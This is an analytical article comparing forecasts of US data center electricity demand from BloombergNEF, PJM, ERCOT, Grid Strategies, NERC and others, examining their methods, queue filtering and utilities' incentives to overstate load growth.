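The Rhodium Group, an energy and climate research firm, published *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026) on 7 April 2026 to examine what would happen to the grid if data centers grew faster than it had assumed. The firm raised the annual growth rate in its September 2025 baseline by 30% through 2030 and by 25% through 2035. A 30% increase would turn a rate of 10% a year into 13%. Rhodium raised the rates because other analysts' new estimates had exceeded the highest ones from a year before.

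In this higher case, data centers use the equivalent of 14% of US power generation in 2030 and 18% in 2035, compared with 10% and 12% in the baseline. BloombergNEF's 12% for 2030 is halfway between the two cases, but its 20% for 2035 is above both. The gap in 2035 is slightly smaller than it looks, because Rhodium divides by generation, which is larger than consumption.

Rhodium uses the higher case to test how the grid would respond and doesn't claim that it is the most likely outcome. The case also isn't independent evidence for BloombergNEF's forecast, because Carter and colleagues consulted an earlier BloombergNEF forecast among other estimates.

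Bank of America's figure is an increase. In July 2026 its analysts estimated that data centers could add about 125 GW of US load over five years, and Utility Dive reported that the estimate came largely from the bank's semiconductor team. A summary of the bank's note, *BofA* (Equity research, 2026), gives the arithmetic. AI chips sold worldwide would need 208 GW of computing load between 2026 and 2030, half of it in North America, and cooling and other overhead would add 20%:

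208 GW × 50% × 1.2 = 125 GW

The estimate is slightly too high because it assigns all of North America's share to the United States. It also counts the power the chips would need, whether or not that power is available. The bank expects that by 2030 the country will need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity for all purposes and that regulated utilities will add only about 93 GW.

The 125 GW is an increase, so the comparable figure in BloombergNEF's base case is the 71 GW rise from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 118 GW in 2030. That is a little over half of Bank of America's increase. Adding 125 GW to BloombergNEF's 47 GW would give 172 GW in 2030. The choice of method probably accounts for much of the gap, because BloombergNEF's own scenario based on chip deliveries reaches 160 GW in 2030, 42 GW more than its base case.

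The lowest of the three forecasts comes from the property services firm JLL. Its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, published in January, projects that global capacity could reach 200 GW by 2030. The Americas have about half of global capacity, and the United States has about 90% of that, which implies roughly 90 GW for the United States. BloombergNEF's 2030 forecast is now 28 GW higher than this, but in December 2025 it was about 78 GW, so it was lower than JLL's when the outlook was published.

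### Is BloombergNEF in the middle?

BloombergNEF's analysts described their base case as relatively conservative and in the middle of other firms' estimates. Nathalie Limandibhratha of BloombergNEF told Utility Dive that the estimates of installed capacity in 2030 span about 100 GW. Readers can check these claims against the published forecasts, although not all of the forecasts measure installed capacity.

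| Forecast | Published | Figure for 2030 | What it measures | BloombergNEF's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLL (derived) | January 2026 | about 90 GW | Capacity | Above, at 118 GW |
| EPRI | February 2026 | 56–132 GW | Capacity of computing equipment, including crypto mines | Inside, at 118 GW |
| EPRI | February 2026 | 9–17% | Share of US electricity | Inside, at 12% |
| Rhodium | April 2026 | 10% baseline, 14% higher case | Share of US generation | Between, at 12% |
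| 451 Research | by January 2026 | 728 TWh | Annual consumption | Below, at about 620 TWh (derived) |
| 451 Research | April 2026 | 183 GW | Grid power, including cooling and crypto mines | Below, at 118 GW |
| S&P Global | June 2026 | 152 GW | Capacity | Below, at 118 GW |
| Bank of America | July 2026 | 125 GW added in five years | Increase in load | Below, at 71 GW of added capacity |

Whether BloombergNEF's forecast is in the middle depends on where the range starts. The range from JLL's 90 GW to 451 Research's 183 GW is 93 GW wide, which matches the width Limandibhratha gave. Its midpoint is about 137 GW, 19 GW above BloombergNEF's 118 GW. If the range starts at EPRI's low scenario instead, BloombergNEF's forecast is almost exactly at the midpoint, but the range is 127 GW wide.

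The claim to be conservative has better support. Only JLL's total in gigawatts is lower than BloombergNEF's. The totals from 451 Research, S&P Global's capacity series and Berkeley Lab (148 GW) are higher, as is the 172 GW implied by Bank of America. BloombergNEF is in the middle when forecasts are compared by share of electricity. Its 12% is close to Berkeley Lab's 11.8% and the 13% in EPRI's medium case, and is between Rhodium's two cases.

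The top of this range comes from a forecast of grid power that the grid may be unable to supply, and the bottom comes from forecasts published early in 2026, so the range doesn't measure how uncertain the future is. 451 Research and BloombergNEF both raised their 2030 figures by about half within a year, so a six-month difference in publication date can matter as much as a difference in judgment.

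### What a list of projects can show

Unlike a national count of chips, a project list gives each data center's location, size and stage of development, so EPRI can forecast demand for individual states. It expects data centers to use between 41% and 59% of Virginia's electricity in 2030, up from more than 25% today, and more than 20% in up to seven other states. Utilities need this detail because they build lines and substations to serve particular places.

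For their Texas forecast, Rosenberg and colleagues checked a sample of sites with 55% of the listed capacity against permit records, satellite images and local press, and interviewed developers. This let them correct opening dates and drop doubtful projects. They concluded that publicly announced projects were more likely to go ahead than the requests in utilities' files, many of which included no identifying information.

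Project lists differ even for data centers that already exist. For its 2024 study, EPRI compared the databases of two commercial trackers, Baxtel and Cushman & Wakefield. Their figures agreed in most markets, but Baxtel had more capacity in Texas, possibly because it included crypto mines, and Cushman & Wakefield had more in Virginia, Ohio, Oregon and Arizona. EPRI used the larger figure for each state. Blanford and colleagues report that EPRI's 2026 estimate of capacity in 2024 still ranges from 35 to 44 GW.

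How many projects will be completed is a bigger unknown, but the evidence suggests that many will not be. In the year to July 2025, the US pipeline in Baxtel's database grew by 113 GW while operating capacity grew by 13 GW. Some of the listed projects are duplicates, because developers apply to several utilities for the same data center. American Electric Power, which serves 11 states, had requests for 190 GW of new demand in late 2025, but customers had committed to only 24 GW by 2030. Few forecasters publish the completion rate they use. One that does, the consultancy Ascend Analytics, assumes that 55.4% of proposed large loads in Texas will succeed, according to Utility Dive.

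A project list also covers only the projects known when it was compiled. Using only projects identified by 2025, Rosenberg and colleagues forecast between 19 and 40 GW of installed capacity in the ERCOT region in 2027, depending mostly on delays. Their low, base and high cases all come to about 45 GW by 2030, because by then developers will have either opened or abandoned most of the listed projects, and the list includes no newer ones. A narrow range in the later years of such a forecast therefore does not indicate certainty.

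A project list also can't show how much electricity a finished site will use. According to EPRI, data centers served by the utility Dominion in Virginia had about 5 GW of nominal capacity in 2023 but a metered peak of about 3.1 GW. In Texas, the daily peak at sites with long records averaged about 20% of the approved connection during the first 1,000 days of operation and rose to 30% after about five years. Owners have reason to ask for more than they use. Dan Thompson of 451 Research gave Grama the example of a 1 MW installation built for an AI application that fails to attract users. The utility must still keep 1 MW available in case demand picks up.

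New AI sites may fill faster than the Texas figures suggest. Rosenberg and colleagues had meter readings for 54 sites, of which 13 were crypto mines and only six were large AI data centers.

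## Forecasts by the grid operators PJM and ERCOT

PJM and ERCOT build their peak load forecasts partly from data center developers' requests, which the utilities in their regions pass on. PJM discounts those requests before it publishes a forecast. ERCOT must publish a forecast based on what utilities report before it can ask the Texas regulator for permission to change it. In 2026, it therefore published a forecast that its chief executive considered too high.

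### How PJM builds its forecast

For most customers, PJM uses statistical models that relate the electricity use of homes, businesses and factories to the economy, the number of households and the efficiency of appliances. For the forecast it published on 14 January 2026, PJM (2026) simulated 403 scenarios based on weather from 1994 to 2024.

Employment and population are poor predictors of when data centers will open, so data centers need to be forecast separately. But past load already includes data centers, so a model fitted to it would project some of their growth. If PJM then added the projects that utilities report, it would count part of that growth twice.

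Mooney (2026), in *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, explains how PJM avoids counting data center load twice. PJM subtracts data center load from historical load, projects the remainder, and then adds all data center load, existing and new. In Mooney's illustration, data center load reaches 550 units in 2031. A trend fitted to the full history would already include 240 of those units, so adding 550 to it would overstate load by 240.

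PJM also publishes the difference, 310 units in this example, as the amount by which data centers raise the forecast above the old trend. This is less than the data centers' total load, so it isn't PJM's forecast of data center demand.

### The January 2026 filters

PJM asks utilities each July for large loads that its models might miss and spends the autumn deciding how much to accept. Mooney (2026), in *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, lists the tests it applied this time:

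- A project counts as firm only if the customer has an electric service obligation or a construction commitment. Only firm projects can affect PJM's capacity market, in which it pays power plants to be available in future years. PJM reduces the size of non-firm projects and counts them only in later years.
- A data center takes at least 36 months to go from opening to full demand.
- Its demand levels off at 70% of its final capacity, unless there is evidence for another figure.
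- PJM compares the requests with national projections, and checks that its economic data don't already include the same growth.

PJM calls the 70% a "utilization rate", but like California's 67% it is a ratio of peak load to capacity.

Suppose a developer asks for 1 GW, has a signed construction commitment, and plans to open in July 2028 at full power. If demand rises steadily over the 36 months, PJM's filters change the request as follows.

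| July | Developer's request | After the 70% limit | After the 70% limit and the 36-month ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1,000 MW | 700 MW | 0 MW |
| 2029 | 1,000 MW | 700 MW | 233 MW |
| 2030 | 1,000 MW | 700 MW | 467 MW |
| 2031 | 1,000 MW | 700 MW | 700 MW |

Without the commitment, the project would add nothing to the near-term forecast. If PJM then cut the project's load by half (an arbitrary figure), it would eventually add 350 MW. The comparison with national projections could lower the numbers further, but it applies to all requests together, so its effect on a single project can't be calculated.

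Even with these filters, projected demand may be too high. The data center in the example would draw an average of about 32% of the power it requested over its first 1,000 days, compared with about 20% at the Texas sites that Rosenberg and colleagues studied. Few of those sites, however, were large AI data centers.

### PJM's results

PJM expects summer peak demand from all customers to grow by 66 GW, from 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036. It expects the winter peak to grow by 67 GW, to 205 GW in 2035/36.

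Compared with its 2025 forecast, PJM lowered the near-term figures and raised the distant ones.

| Summer | Change in forecast peak load since the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| 2026 | −2.6 GW |
| 2028 | −4.4 GW |
| 2031 | −1.6 GW |
| 2040 | +18.6 GW |

The new filters explain only part of the near-term cut, because PJM also updated its forecasts for electric vehicles and the economy. But the requirement for firm commitments did lower the forecast for large loads in the early years. The higher figure for 2040 suggests that PJM has become more skeptical about how soon data centers will arrive, but not about how many will eventually be built.

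PJM's energy forecast suggests that most of the growth comes from data centers. Annual consumption rises by 582 TWh between 2026 and 2036, to 1,438 TWh. That is an average increase of 66 GW, the same as the increase in the summer peak. Extra air conditioning would raise the peak much more than the average, so the growth must come mostly from customers that use power day and night, most likely data centers. Electric cars charging overnight would also raise the average more than the summer peak, so data centers probably don't account for all of the growth.

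### ERCOT's 368 GW forecast

ERCOT filed its preliminary forecast for 2026 to 2032 with the Public Utility Commission of Texas on 15 April 2026. ERCOT projected that peak load would reach 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, according to its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). The record peak at the time was 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reported that large loads accounted for more than 250 GW of the 2032 figure.

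ERCOT's forecast combines its own projection for ordinary customers with the large loads that utilities report. Some of those loads have signed contracts. Others are supported by "officer letters", in which a utility executive vouches for a project, according to Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026).

ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, immediately said the forecast was "higher than expected future load growth", Utility Dive reported. Even for the first year, the forecast gave a peak of 112 GW, while ERCOT itself expected between 90.5 and 98 GW. Demand did reach new highs that summer, with loads exceeding the 2023 record since late July, DiGangi (2026) reported in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*.

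In May, ERCOT proposed two ways to adjust the forecast. The first was to discount utilities' figures by a historical realization rate. ERCOT would have calculated this rate by checking how many of the computing projects in a 2025 survey that were due to connect by 1 March 2026 had done so. The second was to count only the large loads that qualified under a new study process called Batch Zero. ERCOT recommended the second, arguing that the industry had scrutinized the Batch Zero criteria more closely and that the study would lead to a plan for new power lines.

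The commission agreed on 18 June and told ERCOT to use the Batch Zero "base load", the category for the most advanced projects, according to ERCOT's monthly report for June 2026. Unlike a realization rate, which estimates how many projects will succeed, the base load category counts projects that have passed certain tests. Some of those will still fail, and projects too new to qualify may open by 2032.

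### The queue and Batch Zero

Most of the large loads waiting to connect in Texas are at a very early stage. ERCOT's monthly report for April 2026 put applications through 2033 at 445.8 GW.

| Status in April 2026 | Large loads |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW |
| Planning requirements met | 22 GW |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 GW |
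| Operating | 5.9 GW |

Only 1.3% of this capacity was in operation, and developers had not yet submitted a study for 72% of it. Data centers made up nearly 89% of requests in a similar count ERCOT gave when it announced approval of Batch Zero.

ERCOT used to review these projects one after another. In Batch Zero, it instead studies them together and sorts all requests of 75 MW or more into three categories. "Base load" projects have finished earlier studies and keep the full amount of power those studies allotted them. ERCOT will calculate how much power the grid can supply to each "studied load" project in each year from 2028 to 2032. Less advanced projects have to wait for a later batch.

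In June, ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW of projects to meet the entry conditions and qualify as base or studied load. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) reports that about 205 GW was eligible by 28 July, out of nearly 500 GW of requests. The eligible projects apparently comprised 65 GW of base load, 114 GW that ERCOT would have to study, and 25 GW that could be either.

The 205 GW figure was preliminary and should shrink as ERCOT checks the applications. For example, developers must supply a computer model of how their site would behave on the grid. By August, ERCOT had checked 290 of these models and found about 18% acceptable on first review, although developers had time to correct the rest.

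### The August 2026 pause

On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit all data centers seeking a connection before letting them proceed. ERCOT postponed the final Batch Zero classifications and stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on.

The pause immediately affected 17 sites that were due to switch on by the end of 2026 and had completed every step except ERCOT's final approval, according to ERCOT's August 2026 presentation to the commission. Their combined peak demand would reach 6.6 GW over five years, which is modest compared with the queue but more than all the large loads operating in April. The pause did not apply to sites between 25 and 75 MW. ERCOT had counted 157 of these in April, totaling 8.8 GW.

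BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is 70% of the capacity the firm expects the whole country to add between 2025 and 2030, though many of the affected projects may have been due after 2030. BloombergNEF published its national forecast 13 days before Abbott's order, so the forecast could not have taken the audit into account. A delay of a few months would make little difference to the 2035 figure but could push some openings past 2030.

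ERCOT sent utilities provisional classifications in early September, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). Projects that fail the audit or don't respond to it lose their place in Batch Zero. ERCOT planned to file its findings on 10 December, a week before a commission meeting, and recommended holding back the adjusted load forecast until the classifications were final.

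Other figures give a rough idea of how far an adjustment would lower the April forecast.

| Year | Unadjusted peak load (April 2026) | Lower figure | Basis of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 112 GW | 90.5–98 GW | ERCOT's own expectation for the summer |
| 2031 | between 278 and 368 GW | 145 GW | An earlier ERCOT projection |
| 2032 | 368 GW | about 170 GW | ERCOT's July 2026 expectation that demand would double |
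| 2032 | 368 GW | about 183 GW | Derived from the Batch Zero base load |

The 145 GW comes from Klug, in *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*. The expectation that demand would double by 2032 comes from Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*, and the table applies it to the 2023 record. The derived figure replaces the 250 GW of large loads in the April forecast with the 65 GW of apparent base load:

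368 − 250 + 65 = 183 GW

The base load total would rise to 208 GW if ERCOT classified all of the undecided 25 GW as base load. The total assumes that every base load project will draw its full request by 2032, which is unlikely given the Texas meter readings. Even so, adjusting the forecast on this basis would roughly halve it without any change to the projects themselves.

### Comparison with BloombergNEF's regional shares

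BloombergNEF expects data centers to use 34% of PJM's electricity and 22% of ERCOT's in 2035. These are shares of annual consumption, so comparing them with the operators' figures requires conversion.

PJM's energy forecast is broadly consistent with the 34% share for data centers. If growth is even, the region will consume about 1,380 TWh in 2035, and 34% of that is 470 TWh. Consumption would be about 523 TWh higher than in 2026. If data centers accounted for four fifths of that increase, and those already running used 50 TWh (in line with their national share of 5.9%), they would use about 470 TWh in total. Data centers probably use more than 50 TWh already, since PJM's territory includes most of Virginia's, so PJM's forecast may imply a share somewhat above 34%.

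BloombergNEF and PJM forecast similar shares for data centers but may expect different amounts of electricity. PJM's region accounts for about a fifth of US consumption today. If that stays true, the national totals of 5,000 to 5,700 TWh derived earlier for BloombergNEF's forecast would put the region's consumption at 1,000 to 1,140 TWh in 2035, and a 34% share would be only 340 to 390 TWh. BloombergNEF may well expect less demand in the region than PJM does, both from data centers and from all other customers. PJM also uses national projections to check its forecast, so the forecast isn't fully independent of other forecasters' work.

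For Texas, BloombergNEF's share is incompatible with the unadjusted forecast. The estimates by Rosenberg and colleagues put consumption in the ERCOT region at about 485 TWh in 2025, including 25 TWh for data centers. For data centers to reach 22% of the total, they would have to use:

- about 130 TWh if other consumption doesn't grow, an average load of 15 GW
- about 260 TWh if other consumption doubles, an average load of 30 GW

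The April forecast includes more than 250 GW of large loads three years earlier. Peak load is higher than average load, but not by a factor of eight or more for customers that run around the clock.

The 65 GW of apparent base load is much closer. It would draw an average of 18 GW at the 28% utilization that Rosenberg and colleagues' estimates imply for Texas, and 39 GW at 60%. BloombergNEF's share is therefore plausible if only the base load projects are built and they use about as small a fraction of their capacity as existing sites do. If they use as large a fraction as BloombergNEF assumes nationally, they alone could exceed 22% by 2035.

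### Why requests exceed what gets built

Until recently, a developer could join ERCOT's queue by filling in a form, ABC13 reported, so it was easy to apply early and in several places. Experts think much of the queue may be speculative or duplicated (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* notes that a developer can have land, a target size and a connection request but no financing or committed customer. ERCOT's new rules are meant to identify such projects. Depending on how they seek to qualify, developers who want base load status may have to show that they control the site, have posted financial security and have binding contracts with builders. They may also have to confirm that they have a customer and have ordered equipment with long delivery times, and state whether they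 have filed similar requests elsewhere.

Some projects that pass all these tests may still not get power on time. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) cites an Ascend Analytics estimate that more than 80% of new large loads seeking a connection in Texas will not have matching generation by 2030. Neither a signed contract nor a realization rate based on past projects would reveal such a shortage. Batch Zero addresses part of the problem by calculating how much load the transmission grid can carry, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the power plants.

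Requests, like project lists, still show a grid operator where it may need new lines. They are least reliable when added up, because the total assumes that every developer succeeds, on schedule and at full size. PJM corrects for this by lowering each project's expected load and delaying it, while the Texas regulator's adjustment removes whole projects from ERCOT's forecast. A 1 GW site that qualifies as base load in Texas could therefore count for 1 GW in ERCOT's forecast, but the same site would count for at most 700 MW in PJM's unless its developer could justify more.

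## Utilities' own forecasts and their national total

No federal agency publishes a national total of utilities' and grid operators' load forecasts, but the consultancy Grid Strategies has compiled one every year since 2023. In its November 2025 edition, Wilson and colleagues put growth in US summer peak load at 166 GW between 2025 and 2030, about 90 GW of it from data centers. In 2022, planners expected 24 GW of growth from all customers over the same five years.

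### How Grid Strategies adds up the forecasts

Utilities and grid operators report their forecasts to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on Form 714. The 66 forecasts are hard to add up because FERC doesn't appear to check them and some filers use the wrong units. Some planning areas also lie inside others, so a simple sum would count the same customers twice. Grid Strategies' staff use their own judgment to remove the overlaps.

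They also replace a filing when the planner has published a newer forecast. In 2025 they did this only for the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the Great Plains. A draft transmission plan raised SPP's 2030 figure by 16 GW, a tenth of the national growth.

The split between data centers and other customers comes from a separate reading of planners' documents. Those documents cover about 90% of national load, but many don't clearly distinguish the causes of growth. The 90 GW for data centers is therefore less certain than the 166 GW total.

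Five planners account for more than three quarters of the growth. The figures below are summer peak load for all customers, in gigawatts.

| Planner | 2030 peak, as forecast in 2022 | 2030 peak, as forecast in 2025 | Growth from 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 85.2 | 138.9 | 53.2 |
| PJM | 153.8 | 183.9 | 29.7 |
| SPP | 57.6 | 82.0 | 24.2 |
| MISO (Midwest and Gulf states) | 132.8 | 145.5 | 15.6 |
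| Georgia Power | 16.2 | 25.8 | 8.0 |
| All others (derived) | 400.7 | 419.2 | 35.3 |
| Total | 846.3 | 995.3 | 166.0 |

The national total depends heavily on which Texas forecast goes into it. The 138.9 GW figure already reflects ERCOT's 62 GW reduction to what utilities reported for 2030. ERCOT's unadjusted April 2026 forecast is 278 GW for 2029, a year earlier. Using that number would raise projected national growth above 300 GW.

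PJM's January 2026 forecast was lower than its previous one through 2032, the American Public Power Association reported. Wilson and colleagues had expected the forecast to rise, because PJM was considering requests that could have added up to 27 GW in 2030.

Forecast five-year growth rose about 31% between editions, from 127 GW in 2024 to 166 GW a year later. The 127 GW total includes updates published after the 2024 filings. The filings alone totaled 64 GW, so comparing them with the 166 GW figure overstates the increase.

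### Two benchmarks for the 90 GW

Wilson and colleagues compared the 90 GW with two estimates that don't rely on utilities' forecasts. The tracking service Cleanview listed about 60 GW of data centers due to start operating before 2030. The investment bank TD Cowen had projected 65 GW of new demand by 2030 from expected chip shipments. Wilson and colleagues concluded that utilities were probably overstating data center growth by about 25 GW.

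Canary Media reported this as an overstatement of as much as 40%, which is the excess relative to the 65 GW benchmark. The excess is 28% of the utilities' own figure. Removing it would still leave 141 GW of growth from all customers, and Wilson told Latitude Media that the true figure might be 140 to 150 GW. The finding that demand forecasts are too high is more credible because it weakens the case for more transmission lines in Grid Strategies' report.

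Neither benchmark is very strong, though. Cleanview may not track every project, and the 60 GW includes only those with a published size and opening date. That figure also counts the sites' full listed capacity, even though they take time to fill. If their peak load is lower than their capacity, the gap between Cleanview's list and the utilities' forecast is wider than 30 GW.

TD Cowen's estimate dates from May 2024, 18 months before the comparison, and newer forecasts are much higher. Bank of America's chip-based estimate from July 2026 projects an increase of 125 GW over five years, and 451 Research's April 2026 forecast implies an increase of about 119 GW between 2025 and 2030, although both largely leave out the limits of the grid. Even so, the utilities' 90 GW was well above other estimates in November 2025 but no longer was by summer 2026. Wilson's slides for a February 2026 conference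 of the National Association of State Energy Officials still used the original benchmarks.

### Duplicate requests and other errors

Developers often pursue more sites than they intend to build on, and each utility sees only the applications it receives. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data center and applies to three utilities. All three may correctly judge that the developer is serious. If each adds 500 MW to its forecast, the national total rises by 1,500 MW. For the total to be right, each utility would have to count only a third of the request.

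Some utilities try to do this. Georgia Power's model for large loads allows for the chance that a customer will choose another utility, abandon the project, or use less power than it asked for. But a utility can only guess at a developer's other plans. Former FERC commissioner Allison Clements said that no US data center cluster has a "source of truth" about how much power it will need, according to Canary Media's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand*.

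Duplicates and speculative projects may not explain the whole excess. Utilities also have to estimate how much of its requested power a finished site will draw, when it will open and how quickly its load will grow. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, point out that utilities have little historical data on such customers. Small errors in several estimates can combine into a large one. If customers request 10 GW with no duplicates, and a utility assumes that 70% of it will be built and that the finished sites will draw 80% of their requests, it forecasts 5.6 GW. If the true rates are 60% and 70%, the load will be 4.2 GW, and the forecast is a third too high.

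The energy forecasts look more doubtful than the peak load forecasts. With the SPP update, planners expect annual consumption to rise by 1,394 TWh between 2025 and 2030. That equals 159 GW of average load, or 96% of the forecast growth in peak load. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, reported a load factor (average load as a share of peak) of only 82% for its large data centers in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80%. Wilson and colleagues suspect that some planners assume new customers will run at full load all the time.

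The 96% could have other causes. Electric heating, for instance, adds to winter consumption without raising the summer peak. Cryptocurrency mines and other flexible customers may also switch off at the peak, which could explain why average load grows by more than peak load in ERCOT's filing (57 GW against 53 GW). An estimate of data centers' energy use based on these filings should allow for both possibilities.

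### NERC and S&P Global

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) also collects planners' forecasts, but for ten years ahead and for a larger area (the continental United States, Canada and part of Mexico). NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) projects that summer peak load will grow by 224 GW by 2035, mostly because of data centers. Utility Dive reported that this would put the 2035 peak 24% above the 2025 peak. The equivalent growth figure was 55 GW in the 2022 edition, 80 GW in 2023 and 132 GW in 2024, according to a NERC summary. Winter peak load is projected to grow by 245 GW, partly because of electric heating.

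Grid Strategies' total for the US alone is three quarters of NERC's, though it covers half as many years. This may be because planners have far more requests for service before 2030 than after it. If so, their forecasts for the early 2030s will probably rise as new requests arrive.

NERC defends its figure as relatively conservative. It says the data centers in the forecasts are past the speculative stage and have made the commitments that grid planners need before they begin studies. It expects its numbers to be lower than those of the technology industry and most researchers.

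Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, reply that NERC holds new power plants to a stricter standard than data centers. When NERC assesses the risk of shortages, it counts a new plant only after the owner has completed every grid study and signed a connection agreement, but it can count a data center before its studies are finished. Including more of the uncertain demand than of the uncertain supply makes future shortages look worse.

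Four environmental groups commissioned the review, and Wilson also led the Grid Strategies study. The review uses the same data center benchmarks of 60 and 65 GW, so it doesn't independently confirm that utilities' forecasts are too high. But the point about unequal standards doesn't depend on those numbers, and NERC's description of its own method supports it.

NERC also collected its data in July 2025. It acknowledges that later forecasts from PJM and ERCOT showed some projects being delayed or failing in the near term, while requests for later years kept growing. NERC's November 2026 winter assessment still expected demand to grow in 21 of 23 regions, according to Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*.

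S&P Global's analysts have instead surveyed utilities' forecasts of annual consumption. In March 2026, they found that utilities expected data centers to use almost 1,350 TWh in 2035. Their February 2024 survey had found about 400 TWh, but it covered only regions with a grid operator and left out cryptocurrency mines, so part of the increase may come from wider coverage.

The 1,350 TWh is nearly twice S&P Global's own forecast of 700 TWh, and 18% to 35% more than the 1,000 to 1,140 TWh implied by BloombergNEF's forecast. To use 1,350 TWh, data centers would need 230 to 261 GW of installed capacity at the 59% to 67% utilization implied by BloombergNEF's forecast, compared with the 194 GW BloombergNEF expects.

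S&P Global also listed the regions with the most data center demand, led by PJM with about 235 TWh and MISO with 115 TWh. The five largest add up to 560 TWh. These regional figures more likely belong to the 700 TWh forecast than to the 1,350 TWh one, because many smaller regions would have to account for the other 790 TWh in the higher forecast.

### Requests and signed contracts

The national total is already much smaller than the sum of customers' requests. In late 2025, American Electric Power (AEP) alone had requests for more than twice the 90 GW that planners expect from data centers nationwide. AEP's customers had committed to 24 GW by 2030, about an eighth of the amount requested.

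Even 24 GW for one company equals more than a quarter of the national data center figure, although some of it may come from other kinds of customers. How reliable a commitment is also depends on what it costs the customer. Utilities increasingly require large customers to pay for most of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it.

| Utility | Customers covered | Minimum payment | Other terms |
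|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | New loads above 25 MW | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | Credit checks or collateral |
| Indiana Michigan Power (part of AEP) | 70 MW at one site or 150 MW in total | 80% of contracted capacity or of an earlier peak | At least 12 years after the load has ramped up |
| Dominion, as proposed in 2025 | 25 MW or more with a load factor of at least 75% | 85% for power lines, 60% for generation | 14 years; collateral of $1.5 million per MW |

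Under Dominion's proposal, a 1 GW data center without an exemption would post $1.5 billion in collateral and pay for at least 850 MW of lines and 600 MW of generation, even if it used no power. Few developers could afford to sign three such contracts for one project, so these terms should especially reduce duplicate requests.

AEP Ohio (Ohio Power) lost more than half of its prospective demand after its new tariff. This is good evidence that financial terms screen out weak projects, but it also shows how many weak projects utilities had on their books before. Ohio's regulator approved the final tariff only in July 2025, and Dominion's terms were still a proposal when Grid Strategies published its total, so the 90 GW can reflect only part of this screening.

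Georgia Power, Southern Company's largest utility, expects its peak load to rise by 45% in five years, to 25.8 GW. Its model discounts customers' announcements, so the forecast is neither a sum of signed contracts nor a sum of inquiries. The national total is also not a sum of either one.

### Why utilities may forecast high

Regulated utilities earn a return on the money they invest in power plants and lines. A higher load forecast helps them persuade regulators to approve more investment. Brooks and colleagues argue that this gives many utilities a reason to overstate growth. Grama reported that US energy utilities are likely to invest about $1.3 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Their five-year spending plans grew by 20% in a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

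If the data centers don't arrive, other customers will probably pay for much of what utilities built to serve them, as London Economics International (2025) warned in a review for the Southern Environmental Law Center. The risk is greater than with ordinary growth because each data center uses so much power. A forecast for 100,000 homes can be wrong about thousands of them without much effect, but a utility that builds for a single one-gigawatt campus may lose the entire load at once.

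A high load forecast can also raise customers' bills before anyone builds anything. The cost of PJM's capacity auctions rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion and then $16.1 billion, and the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, blames higher load forecasts. But Grid Strategies estimates that PJM could have avoided up to $7 billion of the first increase by connecting new power plants faster.

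Utilities have an incentive to forecast high, but they may not be exaggerating on purpose. They also have a duty to serve their customers reliably, and they have to start building before they know which projects are real. A data center can take one or two years to construct, while a new power plant takes about five years to connect and a large transmission line takes six to ten years to build. A utility that waited for certainty would often be too late. Regulators and the public are also likely to forgive spare capacity more readily than blackouts.

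Bank of America expects data center demand to exceed utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 GW through 2030, according to *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (Wilden, 2026). In 2022, utilities expected peak load to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but by 2025 they had raised that figure to 25 GW, which also gives some support to higher forecasts.

Contract terms make overbuilding less costly for other customers but don't remove the risk. Dominion's minimum payment would leave 40% of the contracted generation uncovered if a data center used no power, and a gas plant can run for decades after a 14-year contract ends. Utilities could use the power for other customers only if they needed it.

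### 90 GW of peak load against 71 GW of capacity

The utilities' increase of 90 GW by 2030 looks about a quarter larger than BloombergNEF's increase of 71 GW. In comparable units, the gap is much wider. Applying PJM's 70% ratio of peak load to capacity to both forecasts gives:

| Increase from 2025 to 2030 | As installed capacity | As peak load |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF (July 2026) | 71 GW | about 50 GW (derived) |
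| Utilities (November 2025) | about 129 GW (derived) | 90 GW |

On this basis, utilities expect about 80% more growth than BloombergNEF does. Adding their forecast growth to the 47 GW that BloombergNEF counted at the end of 2025 gives about 176 GW of installed capacity in 2030, compared with BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW.

BloombergNEF's figure includes on-site generation, which widens the gap further. PacifiCorp, which serves six western states, no longer includes new data centers in its forecast because it expects them to supply their own power.

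The gap would be narrower if some utilities reported the full capacity that customers requested as peak load. The 96% load factor makes this plausible, since planners who assume that a data center runs near its peak load all year may well also assume that it uses its full connection. If every utility did this, the 90 GW would be capacity and directly comparable with BloombergNEF's 71 GW. The truth is probably somewhere between that case and one in which no utility did.

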